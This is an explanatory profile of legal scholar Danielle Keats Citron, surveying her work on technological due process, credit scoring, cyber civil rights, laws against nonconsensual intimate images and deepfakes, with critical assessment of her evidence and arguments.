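# Danielle Keats Citron: career, public work and main writings

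## Education, the Maryland appointment and the articles on automated decisions

Danielle Keats Citron is an American law professor who writes on privacy, online abuse, automated decisions and deepfakes (recordings made or altered with machine learning so that people seem to say or do things they did not). She has taught since December 2020 at the University of Virginia, where she became the first director of the law school's LawTech Center, according to *Danielle Citron*, a Jefferson Scholars Foundation faculty profile.

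Citron earned a bachelor's degree from Duke University in 1990 and a law degree from Fordham University in 1994, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Danielle Citron*. She then spent two years as a litigation associate at the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher and clerked from 1996 to 1998 for Mary Johnson Lowe, a federal trial judge in New York. From 1997 to 2006 she taught legal writing part-time at Fordham. The University of Maryland's law school hired her as a visiting assistant professor in 2004. She became an assistant professor there in 2006, an associate professor in 2008 and the tenured holder of a research chair in 2009. She received a second named chair in 2016 and held it until she left for Boston University in 2019. She did her work on "cyber civil rights" and first advised internet companies while at Maryland.

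Two pieces of American law recur in her writing. The first is procedural due process. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the Constitution forbid government to take away a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". For example, an agency that plans to cut off someone's Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) must give them notice of what it intends and why, and a hearing before an impartial official. This duty applies to government, not to private companies.

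Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from most liability for what their users post. A person defamed in a post can sue its writer but usually not the website that carried it, and the website keeps its protection even if it removes some posts and leaves others up. Section 230 matters most for Citron's writing on online abuse, while the arguments in the articles on automated decisions depend on due process.

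### How a rule changes on its way into code

When an American agency decides about one person, that person gets notice and a hearing. When it makes a rule for everybody, nobody gets an individual hearing, but the agency must usually publish the proposed rule, take public comments and give reasons for the final version. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that software had merged these two kinds of decision. A program that decides benefit claims applies a rule to each claimant. If the programmer got the rule wrong, the program also applies a new rule to everyone, and the public has had no chance to comment on it.

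Programmers turn written policy into "decision tables", which a second piece of software, the rules engine, then runs. They get rules wrong because programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than English and because they seldom know benefits law. They are also tempted to simplify. For example, a flat three-month limit on food stamps for unemployed, childless adults is far easier to code than the actual federal limit, which had six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others.

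Citron's main example was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties. State employees wrote its decision tables and a contractor, EDS, built the engine. Citron filed an open-records request for the tables and the programmers' notes, but received only the lists of corrections. She used these to put the number of incorrect rules between the launch and April 2007 at more than nine hundred. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another refused food stamps to people with past drug problems, against Colorado law.

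Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the system's launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5%. A 2006 state audit found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications it sampled and in 41% of the Medicaid cases. These percentages are not comparable with the official error rate because the audit counted files with any error at all. Press reports put the system's mistakes at up to 11,000 a month, or at most about 340,000 over 31 months, which is consistent with Citron's "hundreds of thousands". Caseworkers began entering fictitious data to get the right result from the program, and officials issued 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

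Citron acknowledged that Colorado was a worst case, but argued that smaller failures may be more dangerous, because a program with thirty wrong rules would not attract auditors and lawsuits and might run for years. That is plausible but inherently hard to test. Her evidence from other states is thinner. In California, a class action alleged that software had cancelled Medicaid for more than five thousand people who had missed an annual renewal that the law did not require. In Texas, an audit found wrong food stamp decisions in four of six test cases, which is alarming but a very small sample.

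### Why a hearing may not catch the mistake

Citron illustrates the difficulty with an imagined claimant in Colorado. A sixty-year-old woman on food stamps loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law can treat people as homeless while they stay temporarily in someone else's home, for up to ninety days, and homeless status can raise their allotment. A caseworker enters the facts, picks her living situation from a list and fills in a field for whether she is a "beggar". The field was real, though neither federal nor state policy called for it. The software classifies her as not homeless, and the caseworker accepts the result.

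The worker may have recorded the stay with the sister wrongly, a programmer may have coded a rule that excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives, or the "beggar" entry may have decided the case. The woman needs to know which it was, because a hearing can correct a factual mistake, while a new rule should have gone out for public comment. The system kept no record of the rules it applied, so she cannot find out. Some actual notices gave no reason beyond the words "Eligibility Denied", and one Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months.

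Even if a claimant gets a hearing, Citron expects the officer to favour the computer's decision because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for more information. Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised the software's decisions, but many wrong ones still went out. She concludes that having a person sign off at the end of the process makes little practical difference. The number of errors supports that conclusion but doesn't establish that automation bias caused them, since a worker who cannot see the program's reasons will approve bad decisions with or without a bias. The study Citron relies on for her remedy also comes from an aviation psychology journal, a field quite different from welfare administration.

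An expert witness could examine the program and show the hearing officer where it went wrong. Whether a claimant is entitled to one depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court's 1976 test for how much procedure a person is owed. Courts weigh the person's interest and the accuracy that an extra safeguard would add against its cost to the government. Expert testimony costs much more than one family's food stamps are worth, so under this test the claimant does not get an expert.

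Citron's objection to this calculation is the most original step in the article. A court should compare the cost of the expert, *C*, with *n* × *b*, where *b* is the average benefit per case of correcting the flaw and *n* is the number of cases the program will go on to decide, with later benefits discounted to their present value. A court that looks at only one claimant compares *C* with *b* and so leaves out the benefit to the others. Once the program is corrected, the correction applies to later cases at almost no further cost, whereas the state must pay for each ordinary hearing separately.

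The arithmetic is right if the agency makes the correction. Colorado is an awkward example because its correction was slow. The *Denver Post* reported the trouble with cancer patients' Medicaid in May 2005, but programmers didn't fix the rule until March 2007. A court that counted the benefit to all future cases would also have to consider how soon that benefit would begin.

Some of Citron's remedies protect the individual claimant, and others stand in for the public comment that rules in code never receive:

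- Every system should keep an audit trail, a log of the facts, of who entered them and of the rule applied at each small step. The agency can then give real reasons. Citron wanted a flat requirement, since a contractor who bids low will leave the feature out.
- Agencies should train hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain in detail which of the computer's findings they relied on.
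- Vendors should publish their source code, the programmers' instructions to the machine. Government could make this a condition of funding, with exceptions for systems such as the "No Fly" list of suspected terrorists.
- Agencies should test the software before launch, during the rollout and after every change of policy, on invented cases that independent policy experts have written and whose right answers they know.
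- Review boards should let the public comment on design and testing. Denver already had a Welfare Reform Board whose members included welfare recipients.
- Agencies should keep people in charge wherever the law calls for judgement about particular circumstances, and should think twice before automating informal policies that never went out for comment.

Citron's own evidence best supports testing. EDS had not tested the policy embedded in the Colorado system, and a single test using a fictional patient with breast cancer and an income above the unlawful limit would have exposed the rule. Testing also does not require anyone to read code, and it can find errors before a sick person has to appeal. But it can find errors only in the cases testers think to try, and Citron calls it an imperfect substitute for public comment. She offers a precedent for the review boards but no evidence that such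 boards catch errors.

Before the article was published, a commentary from the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's centre for research on the internet, called it the opening chapter of a new field of legal study, but Citron had presented a draft there, so the audience was friendly. Stacey Dogan, a later colleague, told Boston University's *LAW's Danielle Citron Named a 2019 MacArthur Fellow* (2019) that everyone was now talking about technological due process, though colleagues usually offer such praise when someone wins an award. Use by other scholars is better evidence of the article's influence. By 2014 Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, and separately Neil Richards and Jonathan King, had applied its model to decisions that companies as well as governments make using large collections of personal data.

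### From benefits to credit scores

Private companies were the harder case, because the Constitution does not require a credit bureau to give anyone a hearing. In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and Frank Pasquale, then her colleague at Maryland, accepted this and asked regulators and legislators to apply the values of due process to scoring systems. These systems are software that turns data about a person into a number or rank for decisions on credit, work, insurance and the like.

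"The Scored Society" used credit scoring as its test case. The firm now called FICO introduced its three-digit score in 1956. The score runs from 300 to 850 and is meant to predict whether a borrower will default. Federal law has let Americans inspect and dispute their credit histories since 1970. Since 2003 it has also let them see their scores, for a fee, with up to four "key factors" behind a decision. No law made the bureaus reveal how much each factor counted, so a borrower could not work out whether paying off a debt sixty days overdue would raise the score.

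Citron and Pasquale argue that credit scores are arbitrary as well as secret. Their best evidence is a study of 500,000 files, in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main bureaus. They infer that a good part of the scoring must be arbitrary. But a footnote in the same article reports that 70% of the spread remained after the bureaus adopted a common scoring system, VantageScore. If a shared formula removes less than a third of the disagreement, most of it probably comes from differences in the data that each bureau holds. That makes the secret formula less likely to be the main problem and strengthens the case for letting people see and correct their data. The article's other example is a single anecdote from a blog, about a homeowner who reportedly lost 40 points after asking who held the mortgage.

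Citron and Pasquale also argue that scores disproportionately harm women and minorities. They cite testimony from the National Fair Housing Alliance and a report for Ohio's civil rights commission, which found it very likely that insurers' use of credit scores hurt poor and minority residents. They also cite a settlement in which the insurer Allstate paid millions over a scoring procedure that affected about five million Black and Hispanic customers and agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts criticise future models. This evidence makes unequal effects likely, but a settlement does not establish liability, and much of the material concerns insurance, where the same score may be used differently than in lending. Citron and Pasquale acknowledge that proving bias in the software would require access to code that the companies would not release.

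They propose different rights at different steps of the scoring process. Once a firm has gathered data on more than 2,000 people, those people should be able to inspect the data, correct it and learn where it came from. The method of calculating scores should be public by default, with closed review where a trade secret deserves protection. People should be told when a firm passes their score to someone else. Scoring systems for employment, insurance and health care should need a licence and regular audits.

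To challenge a score, a consumer would rely on an audit trail that nobody can alter. If the company insisted on secrecy, a neutral expert could examine the trail in confidence. Citron and Pasquale also wanted consumers to be able to test how choices would affect their scores before making them. Their example is a woman with a bill thirty days overdue, who can take an expensive payday loan now or pay from overtime wages in forty days. The loan may be worth taking if letting the bill reach sixty days overdue would lower her score by 100 points, but not if it would lower it by only five. Although bureaus might object that their formulas keep changing, they could still run her figures through old versions of the software and show what each choice would have done to her score on three past dates.

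Citron and Pasquale proposed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, as the regulator. Its technical staff would see the data, the source code and the programmers' notes, test each system for bias and arbitrary results, usually twice a year, and publish an assessment. Citron and Pasquale thought the FTC could begin under its existing power over "unfair" practices, which are those that cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. Their precedent was a 2008 case against CompuCredit, a card company that had used an undisclosed model to cut customers' credit when they spent on things like marriage counselling and tyre repairs. The case was narrower than their plan because it concerned a lender that hid its practices from its own customers. It ended in a settlement and gave the FTC no standing right to inspect a scoring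 firm's code. Citron and Pasquale said Congress would have to legislate for much of the rest of the plan, and they did not expect it to do so soon.

Credit bureaus objected that people would game a published formula. Citron and Pasquale concede that if everyone knew four credit accounts was the ideal number, desperate borrowers would arrange to have four. But they reply that most signals of good credit are hard to fake, and that the risk of gaming is no reason to withhold the formula from a regulator sworn to secrecy. Their point about faking holds for a record of paying bills on time, but less well for the number of accounts, which is easy to arrange. In a response, *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society*, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky accepted the article's account of biased data, opacity and too little human review, and took up discrimination as a problem that needed its own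 analysis.

### Whether publishing the code would help

Both articles call for access to source code, a demand that computer scientists have criticized. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Even experts cannot reliably tell from reading a program how it will behave. And with cryptography, an agency can commit to a rule beforehand and later prove mathematically that this rule produced a given person's result, without revealing the rule.

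*Transparency ≠ Accountability*, from the research institute Data & Society, gives a good example for the first half of the argument. In 2011 a flaw called Heartbleed entered OpenSSL, security software used by hundreds of thousands of web servers. Nobody found the flaw until 2014, even though anyone could read the code, everyone agreed on what the program should do, and many businesses had a financial stake in it.

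Citron had anticipated part of this objection. A systems analyst told her in 2007 that even if Colorado published its code, deciphering it would be slow and expensive, and she included this point in her 2008 article. The computer scientist Edward Felten, one of Kroll's co-authors, suggested after she lectured at Princeton in 2009 that inspectors should also see the programmers' notes, and *The Scored Society* incorporated the suggestion. The objection therefore weakens the case for publishing the code, but not the case for audit trails and testing.

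The cryptographic alternative would not have caught the error in Colorado. The state could have proved that it applied one fixed rule to every cancer patient, but the rule was unlawful. Somebody still has to compare the rule with the statute. Citron did this for hundreds of rules without any source code, using correction lists in ordinary language. For software that follows written rules, publishing the decision tables in readable form would probably do more good than publishing the program. It would help much less with a scoring system that finds its own patterns in data, where there may be no written rule to compare. Efforts to open up government algorithms have similarly shifted away from disclosure of source code and data, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem*.

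### From fair procedure to the authority of agencies

Citron returned to government software with the law professor Ryan Calo. Their short essay *The Automated Administrative State* (Citron and Calo, 2019) revisited familiar cases in which computers cut off cancer patients' Medicaid, purged voters from the rolls and began collection proceedings against supposed debtors. In the full article of the same title (Calo and Citron, 2021), they argued more broadly that critics had focused on due process and similar legal guarantees and had neglected whether an agency that automates still deserves its power.

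The Constitution does not explicitly provide for agencies, which makes their place in American government uneasy. The usual justification is that Congress gives them power because they know their subject and can respond quickly when conditions change. Calo and Citron argue that agencies lose both advantages when they automate, and with them the case for having agencies at all. In their view, better notices and hearings would not solve this problem. They do not want to ban the software, but they think an agency should adopt a tool only when it strengthens the grounds for the agency's authority.

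An early version of this argument appears in the 2008 article, where Citron complained that programmers were usurping the expertise of agencies and that officials would come to prefer whatever policy was easiest to code. She later gave these concerns more weight. In 2008 she mainly wanted to repair the procedures around systems that agencies were going to buy anyway, but by 2021 she wanted agencies to justify the purchase first. Colorado fits the later argument well because the people who wrote the rules did not know the policy, and a known error took nearly two years to correct.

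Calo and Citron's argument depends on automation making agencies less expert, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that it must. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he argues that algorithms promise more accurate decisions and might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do, though he worries about a loss of empathy. Calo and Citron can accept his point, since their test would allow a better tool. But the case against automation would then depend on evidence about each system, and their general claim that agencies give up expertise when they automate looks too strong.

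In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt raise a more basic objection, arguing that much of the writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with other goods, such as expertise and accuracy. They look instead to consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. On their view, an agency could buy software that exceeds its staff's expertise, pass Calo and Citron's test and still lack the right to use it. Citron's older complaint, that programmers make rules that the public never had a chance to comment on, withstands this objection better than the newer one about expertise.

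## Online abuse as a civil rights problem, and advising lawmakers and companies

A year after "Technological Due Process", Citron turned from the effects of government software to online abuse. In "Cyber Civil Rights" (2009), she argued that attacks by anonymous groups were driving women and minorities off the internet. She wanted the law to treat these attacks as a denial of equal opportunity as well as an injury to each victim, a view now known as "cyber civil rights".

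One of her examples was Kathy Sierra, a software developer who blogged about software design. In early 2007 anonymous posters threatened to rape and strangle her, published her home address and Social Security number, and circulated a doctored photograph of her with a noose. She suspended her blog and cancelled public appearances. The same year, 39 people writing under pseudonyms on the website AutoAdmit attacked female law students by name. They posted rape threats and sexual claims, emailed a former employer, and coordinated their wording so that a search for one woman's name would bring up the abuse first. A site manager said he would not remove the threads until the women apologised for threatening to sue. Members of another group, Anonymous, broke into the accounts of a nineteen-year-old video blogger, published her medical history and took down her videos.

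Citron did not expect such groups to calm down by themselves. She drew on social psychology research, which finds that like-minded people become more extreme when they talk mainly to each other. They also behave worse when they feel anonymous, when they see the victim as less than human, and when someone in authority seems to approve, an impression a site operator can give by leaving the abuse up.

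Citron's claim that the mobs "overwhelmingly" target women and minorities is stronger than her figures support. She cites a 2006 study in which people with female names received 25 times as many threatening or malicious messages as people with male names, but it concerned chat rooms, not blogs. The volunteer group Working to Halt Online Abuse reported that 70% of the 372 people it helped in 2006 were women, and a national survey that Citron cited later found that 60% of cyberstalking victims were female. Men were a substantial minority in both of these sources.

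### What civil rights law would add

Citron thought that existing law already covered much of this behaviour. Prosecutors could charge hacking and threats, and victims could sue for defamation, publication of private facts or deliberate infliction of emotional distress. But such lawsuits are expensive and the damages are hard to prove, whereas many civil rights statutes let a winning plaintiff recover legal fees. An ordinary lawsuit also compensates one person and does nothing for others who see the attack and go quiet for fear of being next. Citron also thought that civil rights law could address a wrong that other law might miss, that of driving someone out of work because of their race or sex.

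Several of the statutes she relied on had been used against the Ku Klux Klan. One guarantees racial minorities the same right as white citizens to make contracts. In 1981 a federal court in Texas applied it to hooded Klansmen who had threatened Vietnamese fishermen to keep them out of Gulf waters. Citron argued that a mob does much the same thing when it shuts down a blog that someone earns a living from. Another statute makes it a crime to use threats to interfere with a person's job because of race, religion or national origin. For attacks on women, she turned to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination.

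These laws were least suited to the cases most important to Citron's argument. The two strongest statutes do not mention sex, although most of the victims she described were women. A third law, against people who "go in disguise" to deprive others of equal rights, seems to cover anonymous posters, but Citron acknowledged that the Supreme Court had held that it does not cover private conspiracies against free speech. Title VII was also a weak basis for suing strangers on the internet. In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014), Citron and Mary Anne Franks, then a law professor at the University of Miami, conceded that protections against sexual harassment had little force outside workplaces and schools. The 2009 article is therefore more convincing as a case for new legislation than as a guide to suing under existing law. Citron asked Congress for a new right to sue over anonymous online harassment,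 which was already a federal crime.

In *Law's Expressive Value in Combating Cyber Gender Harassment* (2009), Citron also proposed that the law's more important role might be to condemn the abuse, which does not depend on winning cases. She expected that if the law classified the abuse as sex discrimination, more women would complain, the police would listen and some attackers would stop. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about social norms, which change for many reasons at once.

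When Citron began speaking about online abuse in 2008, many people dismissed those who complained as whiners, according to Stanford CIS's *One scholar thinks online harassment of women is a civil rights issue*. Legal academics were persuaded quickly, and the University of Denver's law review soon built a symposium around her two articles. In *Denver University “Cyber Civil Rights” Symposium Recap*, the internet law scholar Goldman found this unusual because Citron was fairly junior and taught at another school.

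### The comparison with sexual harassment at work

Citron's first book, *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* (2014), presented the argument to general readers. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in her review for The Nation, *Haterz Gonna Hate?*, judged it far broader and wiser in its recommendations than Citron's earlier essay in a volume Nussbaum had co-edited. The essay's civil rights argument became one chapter of the book, and Citron added an account of state and federal law and proposals for better policing.

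The book compares online abuse with workplace sexual harassment in the 1970s. Employers and judges often treated harassment as ordinary flirtation or a private quarrel, and thought a woman who disliked it could find another job. Campaigners gave the behaviour a name, and lawyers persuaded the courts that it was sex discrimination. Citron saw the same dismissal in advice that victims of online abuse should grow a thicker skin or log off. Logging off harms victims for the same reason that quitting did, since people now need the internet to work, study and take part in public life.

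The comparison with workplace harassment works well for attitudes but less well for legal remedies. A woman harassed at work can sue her employer, who controls the workplace and can discipline the harasser. The nearest equivalent online is the website, which Section 230 usually protects from such suits. The victim therefore usually has to find and sue the harassers one by one, and many are anonymous.

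### The case for a criminal law

Citron and Franks begin with a woman they call Jane, whom Citron interviewed in 2013. Jane let her boyfriend photograph her naked after he promised that nobody else would see the pictures. After they separated, he posted one with her contact details, and strangers began asking her for sex. The police told her he had committed no crime. The state's harassment law required repeated acts, and he had posted only once. He might have been prosecuted if he had taken the photograph secretly, but she had agreed to it.

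Citron and Franks argued that consent applies only to the setting in which a person gives it, though many people thought that Jane's agreement settled the matter. A diner who hands a waiter a credit card to pay for a meal has not agreed to let the waiter use it for other purchases. American law already accepted this principle for other sensitive information. Banks, for instance, generally may not share customers' financial details, and video rental records have had similar protection. Citron and Franks wanted the same rule for nonconsensual intimate images, whether or not the person shown had agreed to the original picture.

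They also had to show why lawsuits were not enough. Some victims had sued and won, including a woman to whom a Hawaii court awarded $425,000 after her former boyfriend posted her pictures on 23 adult websites. But most victims cannot afford a lawyer, and some have lost their jobs because of the images. They usually have to sue under their own names, which draws more attention to the pictures, and the defendant may have no money. Section 230 does not block copyright claims against the website, so a victim who took the picture herself can demand its removal. If her former partner took it, however, he owns the copyright. Even a successful claim against one site does not remove the copies on others.

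Citron and Franks therefore wanted criminal penalties, which would worry people who have nothing to lose in a lawsuit. They inferred that civil law had failed as a deterrent, mostly from the growing number of reports and of websites devoted to such images. This growth supports the view that existing law was inadequate, but it does not show how much better a criminal law would work, especially if the police remained reluctant to investigate.

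The figures on harm came largely from a survey of 1,244 people by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a campaign group to which both authors belonged. Ninety per cent of the victims were female, more than half said their full name and a social media profile had appeared with the pictures, and over 80% reported severe distress. The article cites the survey as an unpublished document. A survey of this kind is better evidence of what happens to victims than of how many there are.

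Citing a study commissioned by Microsoft, Citron and Franks also write in the article that employers who search for applicants online reject them about 70% of the time because of what they find. This is hard to believe, because very few people would be employed if it were true. The figure more likely refers to the share of recruiters who had ever rejected somebody over a search result, which is still enough to make a victim's fear reasonable.

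### Free speech and the courts

A law against showing a picture restricts speech, and the First Amendment makes most restrictions based on content presumptively invalid. Citron relied on *Snyder v. Phelps*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about protesters near a soldier's funeral, to argue that speech on purely private matters receives less protection. The law firm Bennett & Bennett replied in a blog post, *Are Statutes Criminalizing Revenge Porn Constitutional*, that this passage in *Snyder* was a side remark in a civil case. The firm added that the Supreme Court had never used the distinction between public and private matters to uphold a criminal law against speech, even though it had a good opportunity in 2010, when it struck down a ban on depictions of animal cruelty.

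The objection is right about the precedents. Citron and Franks could answer that governments already punish people for disclosing private facts. A doctor who reveals a patient's records can go to prison, and few people regard that as censorship. The disagreement is then about whether a naked photograph is more like a medical record or an offensive opinion. It seems more like a medical record, at least when the picture has no bearing on public affairs.

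Citron and Franks were less consistent about motive. In a 2014 article that Bennett & Bennett quote, Citron defended narrow laws that punish only those who act "knowingly and maliciously". But in their joint article, she and Franks argued that the First Amendment does not require proof of malice, and that the victim suffers the same harm whatever the motive. The Vermont and Illinois laws differ on motive, and each state's highest court upheld its law.

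The Vermont case, *Vermont v. VanBuren* (reproduced in full on Justia), began in October 2015. A woman sent naked pictures of herself to a former partner in private Facebook messages. Rebekah VanBuren, who described herself as his girlfriend, got into his account, posted the pictures publicly and later asked a police officer whether the woman had "learned her lesson". State law made it a crime to disclose such images without consent and with intent to harm. A trial judge struck the law down, partly because the state had not shown why civil penalties would not be enough.

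The Vermont Supreme Court reversed that ruling by four votes to one in August 2018, according to Seven Days' *Vermont Supreme Court Upholds Revenge Porn Law* (2018). It applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The majority used the *Snyder* distinction only to help explain why the interest was compelling, so Bennett & Bennett's objection weakens the ruling only to a limited extent. In a dissent quoted by Courthouse News, Justice Marilyn Skoglund objected to the state's "protecting people from their own folly". Her objection is close to the attitude that Citron and Franks had set out to change.

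The majority cited their article for its definition of the problem and for the survey figures on harm. CCRI had also filed a brief, and McLemore writes in *“Revenge Porn” Law Survives Constitutional Challenge in Vermont* that the court adopted much of its reasoning. The citations therefore show that Citron and her colleagues influenced the court, but they don't independently confirm the figures. The court did have other evidence, including a 2016 Data & Society survey in which 2% of American internet users said someone had posted an explicit image of them without consent.

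VanBuren still escaped conviction. In 2019 the same court accepted Citron and Franks's idea that consent depends on context, but held that prosecutors had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect privacy. She was not in a relationship with the man when she sent the pictures, and there was no evidence that he had promised to keep them to himself. Jane had such a promise, but many victims would struggle to prove one.

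The defendant in the Illinois case, Bethany Austin, was more sympathetic. She shared an online account with her fiancé, and naked pictures of a neighbour that had been sent to him appeared on her tablet. After the engagement ended, he told friends and relatives that Austin was crazy and had stopped doing housework. She responded with a letter giving her side, and enclosed his messages and four of the pictures. The trial judge dismissed the charge, reasoning that a woman who sends a naked picture to her boyfriend gives up her privacy. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to two in *The People of the State of Illinois v. Bethany Austin* (2019), citing Citron and Franks on consent, harm and the weakness of civil suits.

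Illinois required no intent to harm, so its law was broader than Vermont's. The court also applied an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, although both sides had assumed the stricter one. It reasoned first that the law regulates how a person obtained and shared a picture, since the same picture is legal with consent, and second that the matter was purely private. The first reason is unconvincing because the law applies only to sexual images, so one has to look at the content to know whether it applies. The second depends on the reading of *Snyder* that Bennett & Bennett had attacked. The dissent suggested a right to sue instead of a criminal penalty, according to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin's *Illinois revenge porn law survives high court challenge* (2019). In 2020, the US Supreme Court declined Austin's request to review the case.

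Legislatures had moved faster than the courts. Only New Jersey, Alaska and Texas had such laws by 2013, but by the time of the Illinois ruling, 46 states and the District of Columbia had them. Congress added a federal crime in 2025 with the Take It Down Act.

### The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative and California

CCRI was part of that legislative campaign. It dates from 2013 and took its name from Citron's 2009 article, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Danielle K. Citron*. UVA Law's *New Faculty*, a magazine profile from her first months there, credits her with helping to found the group, and her CV puts her on its board from 2013. In 2014 she and Franks thanked their colleagues in CCRI and an allied group, including Holly Jacobs, who had written in the *Guardian* about her own experience as a victim. That year Franks, then CCRI's vice-president, wrote its guide to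 drafting state and federal laws, *Criminalizing Revenge Porn: A Quick Guide* (2014). Citron became vice-president and secretary in 2018.

Citron had addressed lawmakers before, including at a 2011 session on misogynistic hate speech online at the British House of Commons. From 2014 to 2016, she advised California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, whose staff had noticed *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace*. This was her longest advisory role at that time. She also joined a task force Harris had set up on "cyber exploitation", the office's term for nonconsensual intimate images and related abuse.

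About 50 companies, including Google, Facebook and Twitter, attended the task force's first in-person meeting. Citron recalled that many did not particularly want to be there. Harris had little to threaten them with, because Section 230 prevented her from prosecuting them for what their users had posted, so she and her allies tried persuasion. Citron gave a presentation on how the companies' inaction harmed victims, and singled out Google's hands-off approach to searches for a person's name.

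In the summer of 2015, Google announced that it would remove nonconsensual intimate images from search results for a person's name if that person asked. Microsoft did the same for Bing. Citron told UVA Law that she almost fell off her chair when a reporter gave her the news, and she credited Harris "with changing the landscape entirely". That explanation is Citron's own, and she was a member of the team she was praising. The order of events is consistent with her account, but the companies may also have been responding to other pressures, since states were passing criminal laws and victims were telling their stories in the press.

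The change left the pictures on the websites that hosted them, but much of the damage Citron and Franks had described came from employers, colleagues and relatives finding the images by searching for a person's name. Delisting could largely stop that without a lawsuit or the site's cooperation.

### Advising the companies

Citron has also worked directly with companies. The dates below come mainly from her current University of Virginia profile, her website and her CV.

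| Company | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Adviser | 2009–2022 |
| Twitter | Member, Trust and Safety Council | 2016–2022 |
| Facebook | Member, Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery Task Force | 2018–2021 |
| Axon, maker of the Taser | Member, AI ethics board | 2019–2022 |
| TikTok | Adviser | 2020–2023 |
| Twitch | Adviser | 2024 |
| Spotify | Founding member, Safety Advisory Council | Still serving |

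Citron's website also lists the dating app Bumble, without dates. According to the earlier UVA Law profile, she had served on Facebook's task force since 2011. The current profile gives both start and end dates and is probably right.

Advisers of this kind can tell a company how its rules affect victims, and may hear of a change early enough to object, but they cannot make the company follow their advice. Members of Axon's ethics board resigned in June 2022 over the company's plan to put Tasers on drones. That December, Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, which had given Citron and other outsiders a formal channel to the company for more than six years.

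## Deepfakes, sexual privacy, Boston University and the MacArthur Fellowship

Citron's campaign against nonconsensual intimate images had concerned real pictures. Around the start of 2018, people on Reddit began using software to put the faces of celebrities into pornographic videos, and a forum for the videos attracted more than 100,000 users before it closed. Not all victims were famous, and one man described making a "pretty good" video of a girl he had known at high school, using about 380 photographs from her Instagram and Facebook accounts.

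Citron wrote about deepfakes with Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas and a co-founder of Lawfare, a website on national security law. They posted a draft in July 2018 and published the final version in the California Law Review as *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security* (Chesney and Citron, 2019). They meant it as the first comprehensive survey of the harms and possible responses.

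The newest technique Chesney and Citron described pairs two neural networks, programs that learn from examples. One network produces a fake, the other rates how closely it resembles real recordings, and the first uses that rating to improve its next attempt. Chesney and Citron expected such methods to spread quickly. A deepfake requires only know-how and some pictures of the victim, both of which are easy to share online, whereas governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons because plutonium is scarce.

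### What deepfakes could do

Chesney and Citron divide the harm to individuals into exploitation and sabotage. A blackmailer can exploit someone who has done nothing wrong by threatening to release a fake that the victim could not disprove in time. A fake sex video exploits the person it depicts even if nobody asks for money. They expect most victims of these videos to be women, as with cyberstalking and nonconsensual intimate images.

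Sabotage depends more on timing. In one of their examples, a rival releases a compromising fake video of a young athlete just as the professional draft begins. Cautious teams pick other players, and the victim can lose millions of dollars even if everyone later accepts that the video was fake. Elections are vulnerable in the same way, because voters cannot change their ballots after learning that a recording was fake.

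The article lists many harms to society, including riots after a fake police shooting, panic over a false missile warning and a diplomatic summit wrecked by a forged recording. News organisations might also hesitate to publish true footage. Nearly all of these cases are imaginary. Chesney and Citron support them with research on how falsehoods spread. They cite a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter in which false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, but that study did not concern fake recordings.

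They had two real examples of cruder fakery. In 2018 someone altered a photograph of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Before the French election of 2017, Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and released them. The damage was limited both times, because the genuine picture of González was already in circulation and the Russians left Macron's team enough time to expose them.

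Chesney and Citron treated these episodes as lucky escapes and predicted that a well-timed fake would eventually decide an election. But the episodes also suggest that famous people can often rebut a fake because journalists are watching, help that the girl from high school did not have. The article's case is therefore stronger on the threat to private individuals than on the threat to democracy, although Congress gave more attention to the threat to democracy.

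### The verdict on each remedy

Chesney and Citron found no single remedy that would be enough. They doubted detection software would keep up with the fakes, and quoted Hany Farid, a specialist in doctored images, who thought reliable forensic tools were decades away. Even good software on the large platforms would not help a woman whose former partner emailed a fake to her employer.

They opposed a general ban on deepfakes. The same technology can let a person paralysed by motor neurone disease speak in their own voice, and officials might use a ban to prosecute people who mock them. A ban would probably also be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. The ruling still allows narrower laws against fakes that defraud, defame or threaten people.

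Suing the maker of a deepfake is as difficult as suing over a real intimate image, and the maker may also be abroad. Defamation law can help because the recording is false, but older privacy claims are hard to apply. For example, a person can usually sue over the disclosure of private facts, but a fake made from public photographs may not disclose any.

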